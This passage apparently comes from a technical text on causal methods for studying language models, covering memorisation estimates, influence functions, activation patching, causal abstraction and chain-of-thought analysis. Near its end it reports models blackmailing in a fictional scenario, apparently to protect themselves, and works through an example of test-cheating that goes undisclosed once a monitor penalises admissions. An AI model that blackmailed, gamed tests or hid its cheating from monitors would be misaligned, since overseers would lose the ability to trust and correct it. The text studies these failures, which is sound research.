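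Difference-in-differences, a method from economics, can estimate how much a model memorised a batch of training texts. It compares changes over time in a treated group and an untreated one. Suppose the average log-probability of the texts in one batch rises from −520 just before training on them to −480 at a later checkpoint. Over the same period, the average for held-out texts rises from −530 to −500, because the model is getting better at predicting text in general. The estimated memorisation is 40 − 30 = 10. Comparing only the final values would give 20, but 10 of that difference existed before the model trained on the batch.

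This relies on two assumptions. Parallel trends means that the batch's average would have changed by the same amount as the held-out average if the model had not trained on the batch. This could fail if the held-out texts were of a kind the model learns at a different rate. No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This holds because a later training step cannot change an earlier checkpoint, whereas in economics people may act early on news of a policy.

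Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published the training data and checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, and the smallest retained nothing detectable. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorised the most recent texts most strongly. Pythia's developers had found no effect of training order on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that different measures and statistical methods explain the disagreement.

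Later evidence also suggests that the order of training data affects a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that a statistical test could still detect the data order from a Pythia model's first 70,000 training steps after another 70,000 steps. The evidence was stronger for a model with 6.9 billion parameters than for smaller ones.

Lesci and colleagues estimate a quantity that describes one particular model and averages over the texts in a batch. The older definition, given at the start of this section and restated in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), concerns one text and averages over random subsets of the data and over training randomness. Lesci and colleagues object that it describes an architecture rather than any specific model. Their version is needed to find out what a released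 model retained, but deciding whether to include a text in future training requires the older definition's average over seeds.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document from the gradients of a model that has already been trained. Let L(z) be the model's loss on document z, and L(q) its loss on a query q, such as the assistant's reply about the Great Wall. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score as

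I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula combines two steps:

1. Removing z from N documents moves the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/N.
2. Multiplying this movement by ∇L(q) gives the approximate change in the loss on q.

A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on q, so z helped the model to produce q.

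Suppose a model has one parameter θ and ten training documents, each a number x with loss (θ − x)²/2. The best θ is the average of the numbers, say 5. If one document is 14, the gradient of its loss is 5 − 14 = −9. H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing that document would move θ to 5 − 9/10 = 4.1. The exact answer is 4, the average of the other nine numbers.

The approximation works here because the loss has a single minimum and training has reached it. Language models generally satisfy neither condition. According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), influence functions for these models approximate the "proximal Bregman response" rather than the effect of retraining. Roughly, this response is how the finished model would change if someone pushed it to predict z less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to their original values. Mlodozeniec and colleagues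 interpret influence functions more favourably, proving that under certain assumptions they approximate how a small change in a document's weight would affect the result of a long training run, even if the loss has many minima.

H is also far too large to compute for a language model, so every practical method approximates it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations against retraining. They trained small models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without any sentences that their filters identified as containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For cases that only the original model got right, they checked whether the ten training sentences that each approximation scored highest came from the removed set. The scores compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "There are few cars" with "There are all cars".

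For that pattern, up to 86% of the top ten came from the removed set. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search scored 100% for reflexives. The approximation that ignores H was consistently the worst of the three.

A sentence outside the removed set may still have influenced the model. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help it learn "the boy hurt himself". For a model trained on Wikipedia, one method ranked sentences for each fact, and 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

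The low score for facts may also reflect chance in the retraining. On one corpus, the second model lost 52 of the 601 facts tested, but the net loss was about 22, so it gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. But they used only one seed, so some of the gains and losses could have occurred even if nothing had been removed.

Their test measures whether the scores find relevant sentences, which is easier than predicting how much the model would change without them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* describes a larger set of retraining experiments, in which 270 models of 67 million parameters were each trained without a different group of sentences. According to the paper, even these experiments do not show that the scores predict the size of the effect. Influence functions may also miss redundancy, where removing a whole group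 of sentences changes the model a lot even though removing any one of them changes it little.

### What the methods can say about the Great Wall

Controlled retraining addresses the question most directly. A developer could train models with and without the documents that repeat the myth, and fine-tune each with and without the comparisons in which raters favoured agreement. Suppose the average rates of endorsement over many seeds are:

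| | With agreeable comparisons | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| With the myth in pretraining | 30% | 8% |
| Without the myth | 12% | 5% |

Compared with the original model, removing the myth lowers the rate by 18 points and removing the comparisons lowers it by 22, but removing both lowers it by only 25. The two effects overlap, so the developer cannot divide the error into a share for each. Pretraining a large model this many times would be too expensive. She could instead vary only the comparisons, or run the whole experiment on a small model and assume that the large one behaves similarly.

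Difference-in-differences could show whether the model memorised a particular web page that repeats the myth, but not whether that page made the assistant agree with the user, since a model can memorise a false sentence and still correct it. To study agreement, the developer could track the answer across checkpoints before and after a batch containing the myth, using myths absent from that batch for comparison. She would have to assume that, if the batch had not contained the myth, the model's answers about it would have changed in parallel with its answers about the others.

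Influence functions could rank the pretraining documents by their estimated effect on the assistant's reply. The ranking would probably include pages that mention the Great Wall or the Moon without making the false claim. The formula also assumes that the assistant's parameters minimise the pretraining loss, which they do not, because the assistant was trained in several stages with different objectives. The developer could still use the ranking to choose which documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

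## Causal claims about a model's internal parts

Training data and prompts affect an answer only through what happens inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, often say that an internal part causes a behaviour. These claims are much easier to test than claims about training data, because a researcher can change one part of a trained model and rerun it in seconds.

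### Activations as variables

In the SCM for text generation, the whole network was one mechanism, f_D. To study the parts, we can replace f_D with many smaller mechanisms. Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token, a list of numbers called the residual stream runs through the layers. Every layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

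The variables of the new SCM are the network's activations, which are the numbers in its internal representations. The network's parameters determine the mechanisms. There are no noise variables, because randomness enters only afterwards, when the sampler draws a token.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of an intervention. A network takes two inputs, and an output above zero means "true". For one input, its two hidden activations are −0.34 and 0.94 and its output is −1.2, so the result is "false". If a researcher sets the first activation to 1.34 and leaves the second unchanged, the output rises to 0.48 and the result becomes "true".

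*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense we already know every causal fact about a network's internal parts, since the code and the parameters give every mechanism. But nobody can understand an answer from billions of multiplications, so the aim is to find a simpler description that is still true of the network.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether one part of the network carries the effect of a change in the prompt. Suppose one user writes that he is certain the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and another writes that he is unsure. Let the score be the log-probability of "Yes" as the next token minus that of "No". It is 4 for the certain user, so "Yes" is about 55 times as probable as "No", and 0 for the unsure one. The test has three steps:

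1. Run the network on the certain user's prompt and save the output of one MLP.
2. Run it on the unsure user's prompt, but replace that MLP's output with the saved one.
3. Compare the score with the unpatched score of 0.

Suppose the patched score is 3, out of a possible 4. The MLP is then a mediator between the wording and the answer. To separate its contribution from the rest, let Y(x, m) be the score when the prompt is x and the MLP's output is m, and let M(x) be the output that the MLP normally gives for x. With c for the certain prompt and u for the unsure one:

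Total effect = Y(c, M(c)) − Y(u, M(u)) = 4 − 0 = 4

Indirect effect = Y(u, M(c)) − Y(u, M(u)) = 3 − 0 = 3

Direct effect = Y(c, M(u)) − Y(u, M(u))

The direct effect covers every path that avoids this MLP, including paths through other parts of the network. Measuring it takes another run, with the certain prompt and the MLP output from the unsure prompt. Suppose that run also gives a score of 3. The direct effect is then 3, even though subtracting the indirect effect from the total gives 1, so the two effects add up to more than the total.

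This can happen if another part of the network has the same effect. Either part alone raises the score to 3, and both together raise it to 4, so removing the MLP's contribution lowers the score by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. A researcher who ran only the first patch might conclude that the MLP was responsible for three quarters of the effect and expect disabling it to remove that much.

### What each kind of evidence supports

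In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their methods justify. They sort these claims by Pearl's three levels, using refusal as the example.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
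| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| On one successful jailbreak, a particular change to the activations produces a refusal | The change would have caused a refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

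The first kind of evidence can be confounded. An earlier layer might detect that a request concerns weapons, and this could affect both the activations and the refusal even if later parts of the network did not use those activations.

The second kind is stronger but easy to overstate. Researchers can often make a model refuse more by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its activations. Joshi and colleagues accept that this controls refusal, but not that the vector is the model's own variable for refusal. The vector may mix several concepts. In the experiments on counterfactual generation, steering for gender similarly changed unrelated text.

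Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to see how common such overstatement is. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so these claims are only possible exaggerations.

### Exact reruns and what they leave open

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems to conflict with the last row of their table, and with the fact that anyone who has the parameters can rerun a network exactly. The refusal counterfactual is easy to check by giving the network the same jailbreak, changing the activations, and seeing whether it refuses.

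A network's computation has no noise of its own, so it is one of the exceptions to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, and researchers can answer counterfactual questions about it by experiment. To answer them for a whole reply, they also need the sampler's saved noise.

Such a rerun shows that certain activations lead to a refusal, but not what those activations represent. They might represent danger, rudeness or a language the model handles badly. The result also might not hold for other prompts. A different jailbreak might reach the answer through other parts of the network, and rerunning the first prompt any number of times would not reveal this.

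The counterfactual also has to specify what replaces the component's output. "Would the model have refused without this component?" could mean that the output is set to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a harmless prompt. Each version of the question has an exact answer, and the answers may differ.

### A study of harmful generation

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied mediation analysis to six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. For each pair, they ran the model on the harmful prompt and replaced one component's activations with its activations from the harmless prompt.

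Their outcome was the probability distribution of the next token. The distance between two distributions P and Q is the sum of |P(w) − Q(w)| over all tokens w, which is at most 2. The indirect effect of a component is

distance(harmful, harmless) − distance(patched, harmless).

If the output distributions for the two prompts are 1.2 apart and the patch reduces this distance to 0.9, the indirect effect is 0.3. A negative value means the patch moved the output further from that of the harmless run.

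Across the models, indirect effects were near zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last. The positive effects came mainly from MLPs. In the late layers, these reached about 0.15 for the instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 0.25 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and only 0.01 for a Llama model of similar size. Most attention blocks had almost no effect, although patching the first one gave strongly negative values. For the bomb and book prompts on the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, the results by layer were:

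| Layer | Indirect effect | Most probable token before | Most probable token after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | "calor" | a full stop and line break |
| 22 | 0.26 | "calor" | "shelter" |
| 24 | 0.13 | "calor" | "shelter" |
| 27 | −0.08 | "calor" | "shell" |

Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs cause harmful generation and send a signal to the last layer, where a small set of neurons acts as a gate. Their measurements support less than this. They measured how similar the patched output was to the model's response to a different prompt, and did not judge whether the patched text was harmful. If a model refuses to explain bombs but helps with books, it would become more compliant as its output became more like its response to the harmless prompt, so a component with a positive effect could be one that produces refusals. It could also be one that carries the topic. Patching between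 two harmless requests, such as one about a book and one about a cake, would show how much of the pattern is related to harm. Tokens such as "calor" and "shelter" do not look like the start of a refusal or a tutorial.

The description of the layer experiment also conflicts with its results. According to the paper, the intervention replaced all the hidden states at a layer. In a standard transformer, all later computation depends only on those states, so the patched run would give exactly the harmless output. Every layer would have the largest possible indirect effect, and none could have a negative one. The experiment may instead have replaced only what each layer adds to the residual stream.

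The evidence for a few gating neurons is weaker still. Patching small blocks of neurons had average effects on the order of 0.0001, and most models showed no statistically significant peak in the late layers. Ganguli and Moraffah take this as a sign that only a few neurons matter, but we would expect the same results if thousands of neurons each contributed a little.

The largest effects were also in the last quarter of the prompt's tokens. A transformer computes the next token from the residual stream at the last token, so information from any prompt has to reach that position by the late layers.

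In a practical test, steering three late layers toward the harmless prompts' activations improved the model's defence against harmful prompts by about 4%. Steering three other layers by the same amount would help show whether the location mattered.

### When a simpler model is correct

Even a well-run patching experiment shows only that a component matters. To show what the component represents, a researcher can propose an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to define what it means for a network to follow an algorithm, treating the network as the low-level causal model and the algorithm as the high-level one. An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of activations and translates the values of those activations into values of the variable.

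The algorithm is a correct abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm. This must hold for every intervention that the alignment can translate.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One possible algorithm computes S = x + y and then S + z. The hypothesis is that a group of activations, L, holds S.

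The test is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached. Take 1, 2 and 3 as the base input and 4, 7 and 9 as the source. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of S with the source value gives 11 + 3 = 14. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, saves L, and patches it into a run on the base input. The output depends on what L holds:

| What L holds | Output after patching |
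|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| y | 11 |
| z | 12 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x + y + z | 20 |

An output of 14 fits the hypothesis. The researcher repeats the test with many pairs of inputs and reports the share of outputs that match the hypothesis's prediction, called the interchange intervention accuracy. If L held only x, the prediction would still be right whenever the base and source had the same y, which is 10% of the time for random numbers from 1 to 10. A low but nonzero accuracy is therefore not evidence that the algorithm is partly right.

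A correlational method could not make these distinctions. A researcher might successfully train a second model to read x + y from L even if the rest of the network ignores L, in which case patching L would leave the output at 6.

### Several algorithms can pass

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same test to a GPT-2 small model trained to add three numbers. At each layer, it compares five high-level models: one in which the network has not added any numbers, three in which it has added a different pair, and one in which it has added all three. Different models can be right at different layers, so a claim about the order of the additions has to specify which layers it applies to.

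A harder problem is that several models can fit the same layer. Networks usually spread a concept over many neurons, and one neuron often contributes to several concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* addresses this with distributed alignment search, which learns a new set of axes for the activations and patches the activations along them. The method can find structure that is not visible in the parameters. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. Its weights did not reveal whether it first compared the shapes within each pair, but that algorithm was a correct abstraction of the network along the learned axes.

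A wrong hypothesis can also pass when researchers are free to choose the axes. Suppose a layer holds x, y and z separately, without adding any of them. A researcher can describe the same three numbers by x + y, x − y and z. For the base input 1, 2, 3, these are 3, −1 and 3. Replacing x + y with the source's value, 11, and keeping the other two gives x = 5, y = 6 and z = 3. The later layers add these up and output 14, as the algorithm with S predicts. The tests for x + z and y + z would also succeed.

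The remedy is to test a more detailed model as well. If replacing x alone gives the right output, the layer still holds the numbers separately. If replacing x + y gives the right output but replacing x alone does not, the network has probably combined the numbers.

With more flexible translations, this remedy may fail too. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear translation can align a network with any algorithm. Most of the computation then happens in the translation. A successful test is therefore informative only if the researcher limits what the translation can do, but Geiger and colleagues warn that limiting it to rotations could exclude real structure.

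### Activations that no prompt would produce

In the addition example, suppose the source numbers had been 5, 7 and 9. The patch would set x + y to 12 and keep x − y at −1, which gives x = 5.5 and y = 6.5. The network never trained on such numbers, so its response to them may not show how it handles real inputs.

Grant and colleagues prove that this problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough patches, a researcher will get a result outside almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the axes.

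They then tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some published experiments go further and multiply activations by as much as 15.

Moving an activation outside its natural range is often harmless. If the later layers respond only to the activation's sign, changing it from 2 to 50 makes no difference to the output. But unusual activations can switch on a path that normal prompts never use. In the Great Wall example, the patched MLP could raise the score to 3 through such a path, even though it contributes nothing when a real user sounds certain. Someone who saw only the score could mistake it for evidence that the MLP does contribute in that case.

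Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by adding a training penalty to the alignment search that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty did this without making the interventions less accurate. On small artificial tasks, a modified penalty also made the interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present the method as a first step. It cannot show that a given patch used the normal path, but a result that still holds with the penalty is less likely to be an artefact.

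### Approximations to patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which is too slow for a large model with many candidates. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If a is a component's activation, δ the change that patching would make and M the score, the estimate is

∇M(a) · δ.

Attribution patching assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the MLP's activation a is 0 for the unsure user and 1 for the certain one, and the score is M(a) = 4a − a² for values of a from 0 to 1. The true effect of the patch is M(1) − M(0) = 3. The gradient at 0 is 4, so attribution patching gives 4 and attributes the entire effect of the wording to the MLP.

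*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. Here H is −2, so the correction is −1 and the corrected estimate is exactly 3. In a real network some error remains, because the score is not quadratic.

The size of the correction relative to the original estimate, here 1/4, serves as a warning score. If it is close to 1, the estimate may be badly wrong or even have the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with attribution patching, then correcting only those with a high score.

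They also found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component's curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Their method takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient. Dividing the patch into five smaller steps and correcting each reduced the error by up to 82% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

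This makes attribution patching a better substitute for activation patching. But if the patch itself produces unnatural activations, the corrected estimate will reproduce a misleading result.

### Who chooses the variables?

Before running any of these tests, researchers have to define their variables. One researcher may count a reply that gives half of a dangerous recipe along with a warning as a refusal, and another as compliance. They could run the same patches on the same model and reach different conclusions about which component causes refusal. Researchers can't use a causal method to choose between these definitions, just as they couldn't use one to decide whether a reward model's scores should depend on length.

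Geiger and colleagues reply that the way a researcher divides up a network is a hypothesis that experiments can refute. This is a good answer for internal variables. Someone who claims that L holds x + y must predict an output of 14, and an output of 9 refutes the claim regardless of anyone's preferences. The answer is weaker for a concept such as refusal or honesty, where the prediction depends on how people label the text. Researchers can at least publish their definitions and labelled examples, so that others can check whether a result depends on them.

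Automatic methods still involve this choice. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, and researchers then name the features by looking at the text that activates them. Joshi and colleagues point out that different sets of features can rebuild the activations about equally well, and they cite evidence that automatic scores for these names can be high even for random structure.

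A method's ability to separate concepts also depends on the data. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the sentiment of the texts changes only when their topic does. A method trained on those texts has no basis for separating the two, so a feature labeled "sentiment" may be a mixture of both. Texts that differ in sentiment but share a topic would provide the missing evidence.

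## Written reasoning as a step between prompt and answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, lies on the path from prompt to answer, as activations do, but anyone can read it. Developers use it to find out why a model made a mistake and to check whether the model is misbehaving.

Let Z be the instruction, including the question, X the reasoning and Y the answer. X and Y each stand for many tokens. The mechanisms are:

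X = f_X(Z, U_X)

Y = f_Y(Z, X, U_Y)

The network reads both the instruction and the reasoning before it writes the answer, but f_Y might ignore either of them. This gives four possible graphs, which Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use to classify models:

| Graph | What affects the answer directly | Result of replacing the reasoning, same instruction | Result of adding a misleading hint, same reasoning |
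|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | Reasoning | Answer changes | No change |
| Common cause | Instruction | No change | Answer changes |
| Full connection | Both | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Isolation | Neither | No change | No change |

Suppose a model is asked whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. It writes that the Wall is too narrow to see from there, then correctly answers "No". A researcher replaces this reasoning with a claim that astronauts have seen the Wall from the Moon, and has the model answer again. In a causal chain, where the question affects the answer only through the reasoning, the answer should change to "Yes". In a common-cause graph, it stays "No", because the model got the answer from the question and the reasoning only justified it. In a fully connected graph, both the question and the reasoning affect the answer directly, so the result depends on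 which has more influence.

A given text has the same effect on later tokens whether the model wrote it or a researcher pasted it in, so confounding is not a problem in this experiment. It is harder to decide what to replace the reasoning with.

### Random reasoning and misleading hints

Fu and colleagues tested five ordinary language models and five reasoning models, each on six tasks in arithmetic, mathematics problems and logic puzzles. The reasoning models write a long exploratory text first and then a shorter explanation, so their graphs have an extra variable for this "thinking".

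The researchers replaced either the thinking or the explanation with a random chain of reasoning. In a separate test, they added a hint such as "I think the answer is w", where w was wrong. They measured each effect as

relative effect = fall in accuracy / largest possible fall in accuracy.

A fall from 90% to 0 and a fall from 70% to 0 both count as 100%, and a rise counts as zero. They drew an arrow only if the change was statistically significant at the 1% level. These are some of the accuracies for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model:

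| Model and task | Normal | Random thinking | Random explanation | Misleading hint | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6% | – | 4.0% | 84.8% | Chain |
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8% | – | 99.4% | 82.6% | Common cause |
| GPT-4, word problems | 94.6% | – | 93.2% | 94.6% | Isolation |
| DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | 99.0% | 98.8% | 65.2% | 98.2% | Chain |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6% | 99.4% | 27.8% | 97.8% | Full connection |

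GPT-4 clearly needed its written steps for multiplication and did not need them for addition. The causal graphs are less reliable than this finding. Taken literally, isolation means that the instruction has no effect on the answer, but GPT-4 solved 93% of the word problems after random reasoning, which it could not have done without using the question. The missing arrow shows only that one kind of hint had no detectable effect. An arrow is also drawn for any statistically significant effect, however small. DeepSeek-R1's graph has an arrow from instruction to addition answer for a relative effect of 1.8%, and one from explanation to answer for an effect of 72.1%.

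DeepSeek-R1's multiplication results probably involve redundancy as well. Random thinking made almost no difference when the explanation was intact, but with a random explanation the model still got 65% right, perhaps by taking the answer from its thinking. Changing one text at a time can fail to reveal this redundancy, just as changing one internal component can when another does the same job.

Ordinary models had a causal chain in 30% of cases and reasoning models in 63%, but models within each group differed widely. Among the ordinary models, Llama 2 7B had no causal chains, GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B each had them on a third of their tasks, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had them on half. The three reasoning models trained by distillation, meaning on another model's written reasoning, also each had them on half. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning with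 automatically checked answers, each had them on five tasks out of six.

### What different kinds of training changed

Fu and colleagues also compared versions of the same model. For Mistral 7B they had a base version, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct themselves, using GRPO and a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. The effects below are averages over six tasks:

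| Model | Effect of reasoning | Effect of hint | Tasks with a causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 39.9% | 36.9% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 32.4% | 39.4% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 30.1% | 19.7% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 |
| Same model after GRPO | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 |

(The paper's text puts the effect of reasoning after DPO at 13.8%, but its six task results average 30.1%.)

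Supervised fine-tuning weakened the link from reasoning to answer, and the DPO version was much less sensitive to hints. But the Mistral models got only about 30% of answers right, so on some tasks there were few correct answers that a hint could change. With the hint, the base version got no addition problems right, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Distillation improved accuracy without clearly changing the graphs. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 84%, compared with 76% for the instruction-tuned version, and each had a causal chain on three tasks.

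The paper's main conclusion is that reinforcement learning on checkable answers strengthens the causal role of reasoning, but its results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct are better evidence that the model learned to ignore misleading hints on most tasks than that it came to rely more on its reasoning. The average effect of reasoning fell slightly. The number of causal chains rose because hints no longer had a significant effect on three of the tasks. On one logic test, a drop in the hint's effect from 3.1% to 1.9% was enough to change the graph from fully connected to a chain. On addition, the hint's effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

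The pattern was different when training started from the base version of the same Qwen model. The effect of reasoning on arithmetic rose from 27% to 89%, which supports the paper's conclusion. But the number of tasks with a causal chain went from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to 2 as training continued.

### Editing a step or sampling another one

Replacing a model's reasoning with random text is a drastic intervention. The model might ignore the nonsensical text and solve the problem again, and the researcher would conclude that reasoning has no effect. Yet the same model's answer might depend heavily on its own coherent reasoning. Unnatural activations cause a similar problem in patching experiments.

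Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoid it by letting the model write the replacement. To measure the importance of one sentence, they:

1. Keep everything the model wrote before the sentence.
2. Generate 100 continuations that start with the sentence, and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence there.
3. Discard continuations whose new sentence means much the same as the original.
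4. Compare the distributions of final answers in the two groups, using the KL divergence.

An older method, by contrast, interrupts the reasoning before and after a sentence and forces the model to answer at once. One problem in the paper asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four binary digits each and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. Suppose the model then writes that it will check this by converting the number to decimal. If a researcher forces an answer at that point, the model will probably still give 20, so the plan seems to have no effect. If the model can continue, the plan may lead it to 19.

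Bogdan and colleagues applied both methods to 20 reasoning texts that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote about ten hard mathematics problems. With forced answers, calculations had the largest effects. With resampling, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including those where the model goes back over an earlier step. These findings are compatible because once the model has a plan, it will usually do the required calculation even if a researcher removes the first attempt. Resampling can therefore give a low score to a calculation that the answer depends on.

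Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with such repetition in *Thought Branches* by resampling again whenever the removed idea returns. An idea's resilience is the number of attempts needed to get rid of it. Resampling this way in effect replaces the sampler with one that never expresses the idea, so the researchers can see how the answer changes.

Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. They collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had larger effects. The researchers suggest that the statements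 about survival are rationalisations. That is plausible, but the experiment tests only the effect of the sentences, and a threat in the prompt could still lead the network to plan blackmail without the model ever writing about its survival.

They also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. These sentences had little effect when they were written by hand or taken from other models or from the same model's reasoning in other contexts. The effects were much larger when they instead sampled many possible next sentences and picked one with the desired meaning, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail.

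The size of the difference depends on the measure. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them in 24.5% of blackmail cases, compared with 11.4% for sampled ones. But handwritten and sampled sentences led to a change of plan about equally often, in 64.7% and 67.4% of cases respectively.

The sampled sentences fit the context better than the handwritten ones, and may also differ from them in content. So the effect of doubt depends on how the model expresses it, just as the effect of length depends on how a researcher lengthens a reply. Resampling is better for studying how a model normally reasons, but a developer who plans to insert a fixed warning into a deployed model's reasoning needs to know the effect of that exact warning, even if it is unnatural.

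### Influential reasoning can leave out causes

Even if the reasoning completely determines the answer, it may not mention everything that shaped the answer. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the reasoning, but the reasoning may not show which part of the instruction mattered.

Macar and colleagues studied this with multiple-choice questions and hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first few sentences after the same question with no hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. This isolates the hint's indirect effect through the pasted sentences.

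The more sentences the researchers pasted in from runs with a hint, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, which suggests many slightly biased steps instead of one obvious error. However, the researchers had selected texts that ended in the wrong answer, and any such text would tend to lead a model to that answer, even if it came from a run without a hint. Pasting in wrong reasoning from unhinted runs would show how much of the rise is due to the hint. Comparing the hinted and unhinted texts gives more direct evidence of the hint's effect. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often with a hint.

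Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. When the model's reasoning called a candidate overqualified, rejection became much more likely. If one name makes the model more likely to write such a sentence, the sentence is still a cause of the rejection, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the name had any influence.

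Developers who monitor reasoning need it to help predict a model's behaviour, which it can do without causing that behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, from December 2025, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as deception. If a model has in effect already settled on cheating and then writes "I will cheat", deleting the sentence may change nothing, but a monitor can still use it as a warning. Conversely, the biased reasoning about the professor's answer affects the result but doesn't mention the hint.

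### When reward depends on the wording

If a program scores only the answer during reinforcement learning, the wording of the reasoning (X) can affect the reward only by changing the answer (Y), along the path X → Y → reward. If the grader also reads the reasoning, there is a direct path, X → reward, and the model can get a higher reward by changing its reasoning without changing its answer.

Suppose a model has to write programs that pass a set of tests, and it sometimes cheats by writing code that works only on those tests. All its programs pass and earn a reward of 1. The developer then lets the grader read the reasoning and subtract 2 points if the model admits to cheating. With β at 1, the fine-tuning formula gives:

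| Behaviour | Reference model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem honestly | 50% | 76% |
| Cheats and admits it | 40% | 8% |
| Cheats without admitting it | 10% | 15% |

Cheating falls from 50% to 24% of programs, but undisclosed cheating rises from 10% to 15%. A monitor that looks for admissions now catches about a third of the cheating instead of four fifths. If the grader had seen only the test results, the proportions would not have changed.

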